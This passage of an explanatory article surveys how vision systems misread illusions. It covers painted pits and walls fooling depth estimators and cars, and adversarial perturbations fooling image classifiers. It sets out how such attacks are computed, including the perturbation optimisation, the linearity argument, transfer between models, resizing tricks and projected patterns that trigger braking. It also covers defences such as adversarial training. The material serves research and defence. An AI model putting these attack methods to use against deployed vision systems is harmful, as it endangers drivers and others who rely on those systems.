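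The trained model's other answers make such a record less likely, because the model often failed to use its counts of an object's blocks to answer a further question about the object. When asked which colours were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the images and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. Even for objects whose blocks it had counted perfectly, the figures were 40.8% and 99.4%.

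Untrained models were inconsistent as well. Across the 12 open models, a model's answer about an object's most common colours matched its own counts for 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% expected by chance. A model that does not detect a conflict between two of its own answers is unlikely to detect one between two parts of a drawing, unless the prompt makes it write down each part and compare them.

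## Flat pictures that look deep

A chalk drawing of a pit in a pavement contains no contradiction. A real pit could produce the same photograph, so neither Waltz's labels nor Sugihara's equations would rule it out. A system that estimates distances may report a deep hole where the pavement is flat. For a car or a robot, this error can matter more than a wrong caption, because the machine's next movement may depend on the estimate.

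### Depth from one image

A system that estimates depth from one photograph relies on cues, which are features of a picture that usually correspond to a certain distance. *DepthCues* (2024) tested large vision models on six cues that people use: height in the picture, light and shadow, overlap, perspective, size, and texture gradient (paving stones look finer farther away).

Two of the cues follow from the projection equation. If the ground is flat and the camera is at height h, a point on the ground that appears y pixels below the horizon is at distance Z = fh/y. With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 m above the road, tyres that touch the road 50 pixels below the horizon are 1,000 × 1.5/50 = 30 m away. Familiar size gives the same answer, since a car 1.5 m tall whose image is 50 pixels high is also 30 m away. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) describes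 these two cues as the only ones likely to be useful in KITTI, a set of driving pictures.

Each cue depends on an assumption. The first formula assumes a level horizon, and estimators seem to have learned the same assumption. *Breaking the Horizontal Prior* (2026) found that Depth Anything 3, a leading estimator, blurred the edges of people and table legs when the camera was tilted. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) found that a ground texture drawn in perspective helped VLMs order objects by depth in most of the cue combinations tested.

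A street artist can paint a pit with the same depth cues as a real one, such as converging lines and shaded walls. A depth estimator has only its prior for choosing between the two, and the prior favors a real pit because these cues come from real depth in most photographs. A poster of a corridor misleads an estimator even more easily, because its cues come from a real corridor, though not one behind the poster.

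### Depth from two images

Two cameras side by side can measure depth by triangulation. Suppose the right camera is a distance B, the baseline, to the right of the left one. A point at (X, Y, Z) appears at fX/Z in the left image and at f(X − B)/Z in the right one. The difference between the two positions is the disparity, d = fB/Z, so

Z = fB/d

If two cameras have a focal length of 1,000 pixels and are 0.1 m apart, a point on the pavement 2 m away has a disparity of 1,000 × 0.1/2 = 50 pixels. The bottom of a real pit, 5 m away, would have a disparity of 20 pixels. The bottom of a painted pit is on the pavement, so its disparity is 50 pixels whatever the paint depicts. Stereo depth estimates become less precise with distance. If the measured disparity is one pixel too small, a point at 2 m appears to be at 2.04 m, but a point at 20 m appears to be at 25 m.

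Triangulation works only if the program can find the same point in both images. On a blank white wall, one patch matches many others equally well. A nearer object can also hide a point from one of the cameras. Points reflected in a mirror can be matched well, but triangulation gives the distance to the reflection. If a mirror is 2 m away and reflects a lamp 3 m in front of it, the reflection has a disparity of 20 pixels, so the program places the lamp 5 m away, behind the mirror.

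Repeating patterns can produce several good matches between the two cameras' images. If fence bars are 10 pixels apart in the image and the true disparity is 20 pixels, a program may match each bar with a neighbouring one and get a disparity of 10 or 30 pixels. If the fence is 5 m away, those matches put it at 10 m or 3.3 m. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests by Sara Rampazzi's team, which found this weakness in every kind of two-camera system it tried. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, part of the car appeared close enough to trigger automatic braking. Rampazzi notes that ordinary surroundings can cause the same error without an attacker.

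### Twenty-six illusions measured by laser

*Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest comparison of depth estimates from one camera with those from two. Its MonoTrap dataset has 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in walls or floors, or like transparent surfaces with something behind them. The team photographed each scene with two calibrated cameras and measured the true depths with lidar, which times reflected laser light. The errors below are average differences between estimated and true depth, as a percentage of true depth.

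| System | Images used | Average error | Pixels within about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | one | 53.5% | 15.2% |
| Depth Anything V2, robust fit | one | 27.9% | 19.4% |
| Depth Pro | one | 47.8% | 21.9% |
| Depth Pro, robust fit | one | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| RAFT-Stereo | two | 5.0% | 77.1% |
| Stereo Anywhere | two | 3.5% | 80.3% |

Bartolomei and colleagues scaled and shifted the one-image estimates to best match the laser measurements. An ordinary fit uses every pixel, so a false hole also distorts the rest of the depth map. A robust fit, which ignores pixels that disagree strongly with the others, roughly halved the errors. Even with this help from the correct answers, the one-image systems did much worse than the two-image systems. The researchers stress that comparing the two families was not their main aim. They also chose the scenes to mislead one-image systems, so the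 errors don't show how such systems perform in ordinary rooms.

Their main aim was to test Stereo Anywhere, which combines stereo matching with depth estimates from Depth Anything V2. It did slightly better than RAFT-Stereo, on which it is based, so the misleading estimates did no overall harm. On Booster, a dataset with many mirrors and transparent objects, the estimates reduced the share of pixels with a disparity error above 2 pixels from 17.8% to 9.0%.

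To handle mirrors, Stereo Anywhere discards matches behind a surface when a reliable one-image estimate places the surface nearer. A painted pit should not trigger this rule, because the one-image estimate places the wall too far away. A painted block that seems to stick out of the wall might trigger it. MonoTrap may not include that case, since the illusions Bartolomei and colleagues describe are holes and see-through surfaces.

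### Choosing between the two estimates

*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger dataset, with nearly 3,000 scenes and about 200,000 images. It covers paintings on walls and floors, printed pictures, videos on screens, holograms and mirrors. Most of the images come from web videos, and the researchers generated the second view and the depths for these by computer. They corrected the depth of each illusion by assuming that it lay in the same plane as the surrounding surface. The real-world test set has 617 frames from 72 scenes and covers only paintings, printed pictures and screens.

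The table gives the percentage of pixels with a disparity error above 2 pixels. The last two columns come from Booster. Image sizes differ between the datasets, so scores are comparable within a column but not across a row.

| System | Paintings, pictures and screens | Transparent surfaces | Other surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 61.5 | 78.0 | 47.3 |
| Depth Pro, fitted to true depths | 45.0 | 64.3 | 53.3 |
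| VGGT | 53.3 | 72.2 | 32.3 |
| RAFT-Stereo | 24.3 | 67.8 | 13.1 |
| Yao and colleagues' combination | 26.7 | 56.8 | 10.1 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that illusions mislead every type of system, but that the effect depends on the type of illusion. RAFT-Stereo's average depth error on the flat pictures was only 4%, and its serious failures were on transparent surfaces. Depth Anything V2 had an average error of 14% on the pictures. VGGT, a large network that can use several views, had an average error of 13%. Yao and colleagues attribute VGGT's error to a strong reliance on cues from single images, so a second view helps only if the system uses it properly.

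Their own system uses a VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, to help decide which estimate to trust. It works in four steps:

1. One branch matches the two images, and Depth Anything V2 estimates relative disparity from the left image alone.
2. The VLM receives the left image, both disparity maps and a prompt about materials that usually defeat matching, such as glass and mirrors. Another network turns the VLM's internal vectors into a confidence value for each pixel.
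3. The system finds a scale s and a shift t that bring the one-image disparities into line with the matched ones, relying on areas of high confidence.
4. A final network combines the two disparity maps, using the confidence values as a guide.

Suppose that on a wall where matching is trusted, relative disparities of 0.2 and 0.6 correspond to matched disparities of 10 and 30 pixels. The scale s is then 50 and the shift t is 0. If a mirror on the wall has a relative disparity of 0.5, its corrected disparity is 25 pixels, which puts it 4 m away with the cameras in the earlier example. Matching might give 12.5 pixels, or 8 m, because it measures the reflection. A system with low confidence in that match would favour the 4 m estimate.

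The VLM therefore only has to identify materials on which matching fails. It doesn't have to recognise a painting, because matching works on paint. In a test on transparent surfaces, adding the VLM reduced the share of pixels with errors above 2 pixels from 68.5% to 56.8%. On the pictures, the combination did no better than RAFT-Stereo by this measure.

### Measuring relief on a flat surface

Many devices have only one camera, so some systems estimate depth from a single image. *The 3D Mirage*, published in December 2025, tested such systems on its 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements. The researchers had no laser measurements of the scenes, but they knew the painted surfaces were flat or nearly so. They outlined each illusion by hand, left out any real objects, and checked whether the systems wrongly estimated relief inside the outline.

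Their measure uses second differences. Across a flat surface, inverse depth (1/Z), which many estimators return, changes by equal steps from pixel to pixel, so the second difference a − 2b + c of three neighbouring values a, b and c is zero. The row 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 has second differences of 0, 0 and 0. If the model adds a dent that changes the row to 10, 12, 9, 16, 18, the second differences are −5, 10 and −5.

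For each photograph, the researchers also made four crops in which the illusion filled at least 40% of the picture. They rescaled the depths inside the outline to a standard range and added up the largest tenth of the second differences, ignoring their signs. They then combined the totals for the full picture and the crop by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so totals of 300 and 400 give √(300² + 400²) = 500. The Deviation Composite Score (DCS) is the average of these combined values plus the value the same formula gives for the average totals. A single pair with totals of 300 and 400 would therefore score 1,000. The Confusion Composite Score (CCS) measures how much the average amount of relief differs between the full picture and the crop.

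As a control, the researchers used an image editor to remove the illusion from four scenes. DCS was 861 with the illusions and 54 without them, and adding noise to the edited images raised their score only to 65. In those four scenes, the score responds mainly to the painted illusion. On the benchmark, Depth Anything V2 Large scored 995 and its predecessor 495. The researchers suggest that the newer model produces sharper detail, including false detail.

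The surroundings made a large difference in some pictures. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 returned a flat road from the full picture but large obstacles from a crop of the same stretch. All the Depth Anything versions that the researchers plotted generally produced stronger false relief from the crops. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because the software enlarged the full-picture depth map to match the crop, and enlargement smooths relief. In the control experiment, CCS was about five times as high with the illusions as without them, but this can't rule out the artefact, since a flat depth map has little relief to smooth.

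Both scores can also miss serious errors. A model that turns a pavement into a smooth upright wall adds no false relief, and the researchers found that some outdoor versions of Depth Anything V2 did fill the illusion with a patch of constant depth. CCS compares only the average amount of relief, so a pit in one view and a ridge in the other could cancel out.

### Training a model to ignore the paint

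The researchers then trained Depth Anything V2 Large to produce less false relief. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher and added about 4 million adjustable weights to a second copy, the student. Inside each outline, training penalised second differences in the student's depths and pulled those depths towards planes fitted to the teacher's depths just outside the outline. Outside the outlines, training kept the student close to the teacher. They used 421 scenes for training and 47 for testing.

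DCS fell from 995 to 59, and CCS fell by 87%. The drop in DCS is unsurprising, because the training penalised nearly the same quantity that DCS measures. The result on Yao and colleagues' real pictures, which were not part of the training, is more convincing. Average depth error on them fell from 14% to 3%, about the same as for the two-camera systems. But the overall scale and shift of the one-image estimate still came from the true depths, so the trained model could not replace a second camera for measuring distances in metres.

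Another experiment shows why DCS is not enough on its own. When the researchers retrained the whole encoder without the safeguards, DCS fell further, to 28, but the model could identify the nearer of two points in ordinary pictures only 58.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The full method scored 96.1%. A much simpler method, which only pulled the outlined area towards a plane, scored 93.0% with a DCS of 60, so the more elaborate training added only a little.

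This kind of training changes the model's prior but can't add information that the photograph lacks. If a real pit and a painted one produce the same image, a model that treats the painted pit as flat will also treat the real one as flat. The researchers did not test potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, which they name as a limitation. A test of painted holes also needs real ones, because a current VLM could pass by returning flat depth for both. In an example from *SpatialArena* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra returned nearly flat depth for a scene that was not flat.

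### Moving the head or the camera

People judge depth using more cues than a photograph can supply. *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) lists nine, four of which depend on the real surface rather than on what it depicts: the difference between the two eyes' views, the effect of moving the head, the inward turn of the eyes, and the focus of the eye's lens.

Moving sideways can reveal that a pit drawn in chalk is flat. If a viewer stands 3 m from the drawing and the pit's bottom appears to be 6 m away, a 30 cm step to the side shifts a point straight ahead on the pavement by about 5.7 degrees, while the bottom of a real pit would shift by only 2.9. The drawing also begins to look stretched, because the artist designed it for one viewpoint. A person who has only a photograph can't use these cues. *The 3D Mirage* did not test people, so its scores don't show whether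 they would judge the same photographs better than the models do.

A robot can move its camera to tell a flat picture from a real scene. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with one photograph and compares two explanations of a marked area, such as a real corridor and a flat picture of one. For each available camera movement, it predicts how the area would change under each explanation, then picks the movement for which the predictions differ most. It takes a second photograph after that movement and checks which prediction fits better. If no available movement would make the predictions differ enough, the system gives no answer.

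Karim and colleagues tested this on 135 areas in 44 real scenes, with starting estimates from 12 networks. One movement reduced the median error in the surface's position by 31.5%. In simulated scenes that no available movement could resolve, a version that always had to answer was confident 76.4% of the time, while the full system was never confident. In their basic model of a window, the view through the glass moves exactly as it would without the glass, so movement can't reveal the pane and the system needs another cue, such as a reflection.

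They also report that the 12 networks had larger errors inside the pictured area than outside it on 33.4% of images. If pictures had no effect and the two areas were equally difficult, the error would be larger inside about half the time, so the 33.4% figure does not mean that the pictures misled the networks a third of the time.

### A painted wall across the road

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes videos, drove a Tesla Model Y at a Styrofoam wall made to look like the road ahead. Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* reports that the car went straight through at 40 mph (about 18 m/s). A Lexus prototype with lidar stopped before the wall. The Tesla was using Autopilot, its basic driver assistance system, not the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD).

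Critics pointed out that Autopilot had switched off just before the crash. According to Tangermann in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*, Rober replied that it disengaged 17 frames before impact and that his feet were not touching the pedals. If the footage runs at 30 frames per second, 17 frames last 0.57 seconds. At 40 mph, the car travels about 10 m in that time, but it needs about 20 m to stop under hard braking. It was therefore already too late to stop the car when Autopilot switched off, whatever the reason.

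Kyle Paul, another video maker, repeated the test with FSD later that month. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) identifies his cars as a 2022 Model Y and a 2025 Cybertruck. According to InsideEVs, the Model Y had Tesla's older computer, Hardware 3, and FSD version 12.5.4.2. It did not react to the wall on any run, so Paul had to brake each time. The car registered the wall only when almost touching it, which Carscoops suggests may have been due to the parking sensors.

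The Cybertruck, with newer cameras, the Hardware 4 computer and FSD 13.2.8, stopped by itself both times. MotorBiscuit notes that Paul ran these tests in the evening, so the light had changed along with the cameras, computer and software, and the comparison can't show which of them mattered. It does show that a car can stop for such a wall without lidar. Both tests are informal and use software from early 2025, so neither is evidence about Tesla's current systems.

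Lidar detects the wall because its measurement doesn't depend on the picture. A laser pulse takes about 200 billionths of a second to reach a wall 30 m away and return, whether the wall is white or painted as a road. Radar might have missed Rober's wall, because styrofoam is mostly air and reflects radio waves weakly. Paul's wall had a truck behind it, which would have reflected radio waves strongly.

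The car's motion can also help distinguish a painted scene from a real one. Suppose a car is 30 m from the wall, and a painted tree that looks 100 m away is 60 pixels from the point the car is heading towards. After the car has driven 6 m, which takes a third of a second at 40 mph, the painted tree is 60 × 30/24 = 75 pixels from that point. A real tree would be only 60 × 100/94 ≈ 64 pixels from it. The difference is smaller when the car is farther from the wall, and things close to that point hardly move in either case. A system that compares successive frames could still detect that the whole scene is expanding like a flat sheet. The Cybertruck may have used this cue, or it may have detected the edges of the wall or a mismatch in the evening light.

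## From misreading to deliberate attack

Rober's painted wall could fool a person who had only a photograph of it. Attackers can also fool a model with changes that people barely notice, which looks like a different weakness. If both weaknesses had the same cause, a model's mistakes on duck-rabbits and illusions would indicate its vulnerability to attack, and training that fixed one weakness would help with the other. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, so nearly all the evidence on whether they share a cause is indirect.

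### How tiny changes add up

A road painted on a wall to deceive a car is an adversarial example in the broad sense. Most research uses a narrower definition, which Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, write as an optimisation problem. Let x be an image, y its correct label and L the penalty for a wrong answer, such as the −ln q used in training. The attacker looks for the change δ that will

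maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, ε = 4 means no colour value may change by more than 4 levels. An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer minimises the penalty for that answer instead.

A very simple classifier shows why small changes can be enough. It multiplies every colour value by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means duck while a negative one means rabbit. An image 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. Let every weight be either 0.0001 or −0.0001, and let a photograph of a duck score 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. Now change every value by 2 levels, each in the direction that lowers the total. One such change lowers it by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by

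150,528 × 0.0002 ≈ 30

The score is now −25, and the classifier assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the duck being a rabbit. If the changes had random directions, most would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.0002 × √150,528 ≈ 0.08.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2015. Real networks are not linear, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) points out that they need only behave roughly linearly over small changes for the same thing to happen. The example also shows why a test with random noise, like the one Lee and colleagues ran on GLM-5.3, reveals little about resistance to attack. Keeping a model's details secret is only a partial defence, because changes designed for one model often fool another. Resizing can also make a model receive a different picture from the one a person sees. Defences against this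 are averaging neighbouring pixels before shrinking the image and checking the version the model receives.

The definition assumes that y is still the right label after every permitted change. That is reasonable for a clear photograph of a dog, but an ambiguous image may have no single right label, and a slight change to it can justify a different answer. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) measures how the answers of people and classifiers change across series of generated pictures that gradually turn from one subject into another. A picture in the middle of a series lies near people's boundary between two categories, whereas a successful adversarial example has crossed the model's boundary while remaining far from people's. If the two boundaries were in the same place, small changes could change a model's answer only on pictures that people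 also found ambiguous.

### Small changes and human eyes

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether changes designed to fool networks also affect people. They used photographs of dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, they computed a change that made ten networks choose the other member of the pair. Before each image reached the networks, a filter blurred it as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel could change by up to an eighth of the brightness scale (ε = 32). The changes were easy to see, but someone with time to look would still see the same subject in the picture.

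Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by scrambled patterns, and pressed a button for one of the two categories. As a control, the researchers turned the same change upside down before adding it to the photograph. The upside-down version was just as strong, but it changed the answers of two other networks less than 1.5% of the time, while the upright version succeeded against them 57% to 89% of the time.

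People also made more mistakes with the intended version, though the difference was much smaller. Accuracy was lower than with the control for 22 of the 35 people who saw pets, 16 of the 24 who saw spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who saw vegetables. In another condition, neither choice was correct. For example, someone might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer cat or dog. People chose the intended animal more often than chance. Poor image quality alone would not have pushed them towards one particular wrong answer.

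Five years later, several of the same researchers removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) first reports an experiment that appears to use the 2018 data, since every group has the same number of people. It puts the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. When 50 other people sorted cats and dogs with unlimited time, they were wrong on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that such strong changes may just hide parts of the animal.

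In their main experiments, the researchers avoided this problem by showing two altered copies of one photograph side by side. One copy of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted copy would give the same answer to both questions, so they would have no advantage. The researchers used values of ε from 2 to 16, and 389 people took part in this version.

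At ε = 2, people chose the copy that the networks favoured on 52% of trials, while a network not used to design the changes chose it on 85.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the human figure is consistent with people following the change on 4% of trials and guessing on the rest (4 + 96/2 = 52). The same calculation gives about 71% for the network. The human effect is reliable because so many people took part, and it grew with ε, but it is a slight bias in a forced choice. When people were shown a single altered picture and asked what it was, they made few errors even at ε = 16.

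Researchers disagree about how much such agreement means. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported in 2019 that people could anticipate the labels machines gave to many kinds of adversarial image, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argued that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by having only a few answers to choose from. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' paired copies leave less room for guesses based on colour, but participants could still have noticed a faint cat-like curve in the omelette without the image looking like a cat to them.

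When 396 people compared images altered using a vision transformer with images altered using a convolutional network, they more often chose the transformer's as resembling the intended category. The transformer's changes tended to follow the edges of objects in the photograph. People and networks seem to be sensitive to some of the same weak patterns, but these patterns affect the networks' answers far more.

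### Training a network to resist

Adversarial training, the standard defence, tries to reduce that influence. At each step, a program searches for the most damaging permitted change to a training image, then trains the network to give the altered image its original label. In symbols, ordinary training chooses weights that make the average of L(x, y) small, whereas adversarial training chooses weights that make the average of

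max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

small. The search makes training expensive. If it takes three steps, as it did for the classifiers in the table below, each update needs about four passes through the network instead of one.

This training also changes what an attacker has to do. Suppose photographs of cats and dogs differ by an average of 1 brightness level in a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, and by 60 levels around the muzzle. An ordinary network uses both differences to tell the animals apart. An attacker who can change each pixel by 4 levels can easily replace the cat's faint pattern with the dog's, so the pattern becomes useless or harmful under adversarial training. The same change covers only a fifteenth of the difference at the muzzle. The network therefore learns to rely on the muzzle, and an attacker has to redraw part of it to change the network's answer.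 The resulting image looks like an animal between a cat and a dog, and a person may hesitate over it too.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found this effect in people. Fairly small changes designed with adversarially trained networks strongly altered which category people saw, whereas changes designed with ordinary networks did not. The researchers call these changes "wormholes" because they lead from a picture of one thing to a nearby picture that people see as something else. They do not claim that this method finds every wormhole, or that every change it produces will work on people. But the result makes human vision look less stable than the 52% figure does. Much of the apparent stability in earlier experiments may have come from using changes suited to ordinary networks rather than to people.

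The table compares four strong classifiers to show how much protection the training gives. The test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and a set of attacks called AutoAttack with ε = 4. The last column gives the share of originally correct answers that the attacks overturned.

| Classifier | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Correct answers lost |
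|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 24% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 22% |

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues checked these scores themselves and published them in November 2026 in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They had picked the classifiers for their high accuracy under attack, two of them from RobustBench, a public ranking they consulted in February 2025, so later classifiers may do better. These classifiers are better protected than an ordinary network, which gives almost no correct answers under a strong attack, but even the best of the four loses more than a fifth of its correct answers to changes of 4 levels.

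Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. An ordinary version of ResNet-101 in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment scored 77.0%, 6 points above the adversarially trained one. The two differ in design details and were tested on different photographs, so this is only a rough estimate of the drop. Ordinary networks in Veerabadran and colleagues' study exceeded 86%, well above the best classifier in the table, though they may also have had more training data.

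These scores do not apply to VLMs. VLMs have the same kind of weakness, because a change that alters the vision encoder's output also reaches the language model, and an attacker can use the text input as well. But a VLM answers in sentences, so the tester has to decide which changes of wording count as a successful attack. Comparable public figures for the newest VLMs are hard to find, and high scores on ordinary or noisy photographs do not show how well a model resists deliberate attack.

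### Pictures that divide the models

A network can resist every change of 4 levels and still put its boundaries in strange places, because the training images cover only a tiny part of all possible images. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, looked for such places by making pictures on which two models disagree. To set model A's "7" against model B's "3", they started from random noise and adjusted it to raise the smallest of four numbers:

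- the probability of a 7 according to A
- 1 minus the probability of a 3 according to A
- the probability of a 3 according to B
- 1 minus the probability of a 7 according to B

If A gives the 7 a probability of 0.9 and the 3 a probability of 0.1, while B gives the 3 a probability of 0.8 and the 7 a probability of 0.05, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the score is 0.8. The researchers accepted pictures that scored at least 0.75.

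Golan and colleagues argue that at least one model must be wrong about any such picture, whatever the right answer is. This follows because each model also rules out the other's reading. If one model had only labelled a duck-rabbit "duck" and the other "rabbit", both answers would be acceptable. If people see both a 3 and a 7, both models are wrong. The researchers had each model score every digit separately, so the probabilities did not have to add up to one, and people could also rate several digits as present, or none.

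Thirty people rated 720 of these pictures and 100 ordinary handwritten digits to test nine models. Sixty people rated 420 such pictures and 60 photographs to test seven models trained on CIFAR-10. When the program made a picture on which two ordinary classifiers disagreed, it usually meant nothing to people. The models that best predicted people's ratings had learned what images of each class look like, not only how to tell the classes apart. Adversarially trained classifiers came second on the CIFAR-10 pictures. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

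Reznik and colleagues, including Golan, applied the same idea to the four robust classifiers in the table. They searched for pictures with an image generator instead of starting from noise, so that the results would contain something like an object. They used 1,008 pictures, each made so that two classifiers would place it in different categories, out of eight that included lion and race car. Sixty people took part, with ten judging each picture by choosing between the two categories. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other people who saw the picture matched them at least 85% of the time.

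The scores near 50% are partly a result of the experiment's design. Each picture tested two classifiers against each other, so a person's choice always matched exactly one of them. The average over the four classifiers therefore had to be 50%, however closely they resembled people. One classifier could still have matched people far better than the others, and the researchers' simulations show that it would have scored about 86%. No classifier scored that high, even on pictures about which all ten people agreed.

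Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer measure because they were not used to make the pictures. They matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Those that were more accurate under attack did not agree more closely with people. Strong classifiers disagree on all of these pictures, so the gap would probably be smaller on everyday photographs. Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary classifiers, so the experiment cannot show whether adversarial training brought the robust ones closer to people, though earlier results from Golan and colleagues suggest that it does.

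### Changes that a model misses

In an adversarial example, a small change to the input affects a model too much. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the opposite problem, large changes that affect a model too little. They recorded a network's activity at one layer for a photograph, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity. They call the result a model metamer. All later layers respond to the metamer as they do to the photograph, so the network gives both the same label.

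In each experiment, about 20 people sorted metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but those made from the last layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. This happened with all ten standard vision networks, and training on pictures that discourage reliance on texture did not help.

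Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognise, though not as easy as photographs. Training with random changes of the same size had no such benefit. Across 26 vision networks, resistance to attack correlated with how well people recognised the metamers (0.73), but most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate group of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a group of that size.

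Feather and colleagues also compared two networks that seemed equally resistant for different reasons. One averages neighbouring values before each reduction in size, as software does to prevent aliasing when it shrinks a picture. The other begins with filters modelled on the first visual area of the brain and adds noise during training. The averaging network had far more recognisable metamers. However, Hoak and colleagues had to exclude all brain-inspired networks of this type from their study because AutoAttack did not run properly on them. They suspect that earlier tests overestimated the resistance of these networks. If so, the two networks that Feather and colleagues compared may not have been equally resistant.

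Recordings from monkeys also suggest that resistance to attack does not make a network similar to a brain overall. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with activity in two visual areas of the macaque brain and found them no more similar to it than ordinary networks were. The nine strongly resembled one another despite their different designs, so adversarial training may lead networks to a shared solution that differs from both ordinary networks and the brain. This is compatible with the recognisable metamers, because a network can share the features people use to name an object and still organise its internal activity differently.

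### One weakness or two

Illusions and attacks may not have a single cause, since people respond to them differently. People fall for the Müller-Lyer figure every time, but a change of 2 levels that sways a network on most trials hardly affects them. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) goes further and argues that illusions and attacks differ in nature. Good illusions take skill to invent and exploit different parts of the visual system, whereas a program can find adversarial examples for many photographs in a single step.

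The difference in effort may be due more to access than to vision, because a program can calculate how every pixel affects a network's answer but not a brain's. Reznik and colleagues cite Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own weaknesses, which remain hidden because nobody can search for them directly. The wormholes fit this idea, since researchers found stronger effects on people as soon as they had a better substitute for the human visual system to search with.

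In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (November 2026), Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues traced an illusion and an attack to the same weakness in one system. They know of no earlier study that had done so. The system, FlyNet, simulates 45,669 neurons in a fruit fly's visual system, with connections copied from a real fly. A small network used FlyNet's activity to judge whether an approaching object would hit the fly or miss it.

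The illusion was reverse-phi, in which a moving pattern swaps light and dark between frames and seems to move backwards. It works on flies and people. Motion detectors of the kind found in flies compare neighbouring points at two moments. If C is a point's brightness relative to the average, and the inner point is nearer the centre of the object's expansion than the outer one, the detector computes

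g = C(inner, before) × C(outer, now) − C(outer, before) × C(inner, now)

When a bright spot moves outwards, it was at the inner point before and is at the outer point now, so g = 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, which signals an approaching object. If the spot turns dark on the way, C(outer, now) becomes −1 and g = −1, as if the object were receding.

When the researchers showed FlyNet an object on a collision course and flipped its contrast, the estimated probability of a hit fell sharply at each flip and then recovered. They also computed a fixed surface texture that made FlyNet miss the collision, and found that it also reversed the average value of g. When they chose a texture only to minimize g, without using FlyNet, the estimated probability of a hit fell to about 30%, but it stayed above 80% when they maximized g. Other textures just as unlike the training examples restored the correct answer, so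 the strangeness of the textures did not cause the errors.

This is good evidence that an illusion and an attack can exploit the same computation, but it covers only one motion illusion in a simulated insect, where the weakness lies in a simple formula that the fly's circuits are known to approximate. Nobody has identified an equivalent formula for the duck-rabbit or the Müller-Lyer figure in an image classifier. *Illusions as Features* comes closest. It traced error signals back through an attack-resistant ResNet-50 and found edge-like patterns where people see the borders of an illusory Kanizsa square, so resistant networks can produce something like an illusion. The reading they favoured depended on their training images. With Rubin's vase, the patterns looked like faces in a network trained on faces and like a vase in one trained on ImageNet.

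No study of still pictures appears to have measured both resistance to attack and performance on illusions or bistable images across the same set of models. The closest is Peterson and colleagues' work on CIFAR-10, in which training on labels that recorded people's disagreements gave almost no protection against a strong attack. A network can evidently learn which images people are unsure about and still change its answers to other images after small alterations. Conversely, Reznik and colleagues' classifiers withstand many attacks but still disagree with people about unusual pictures that most people judge alike.

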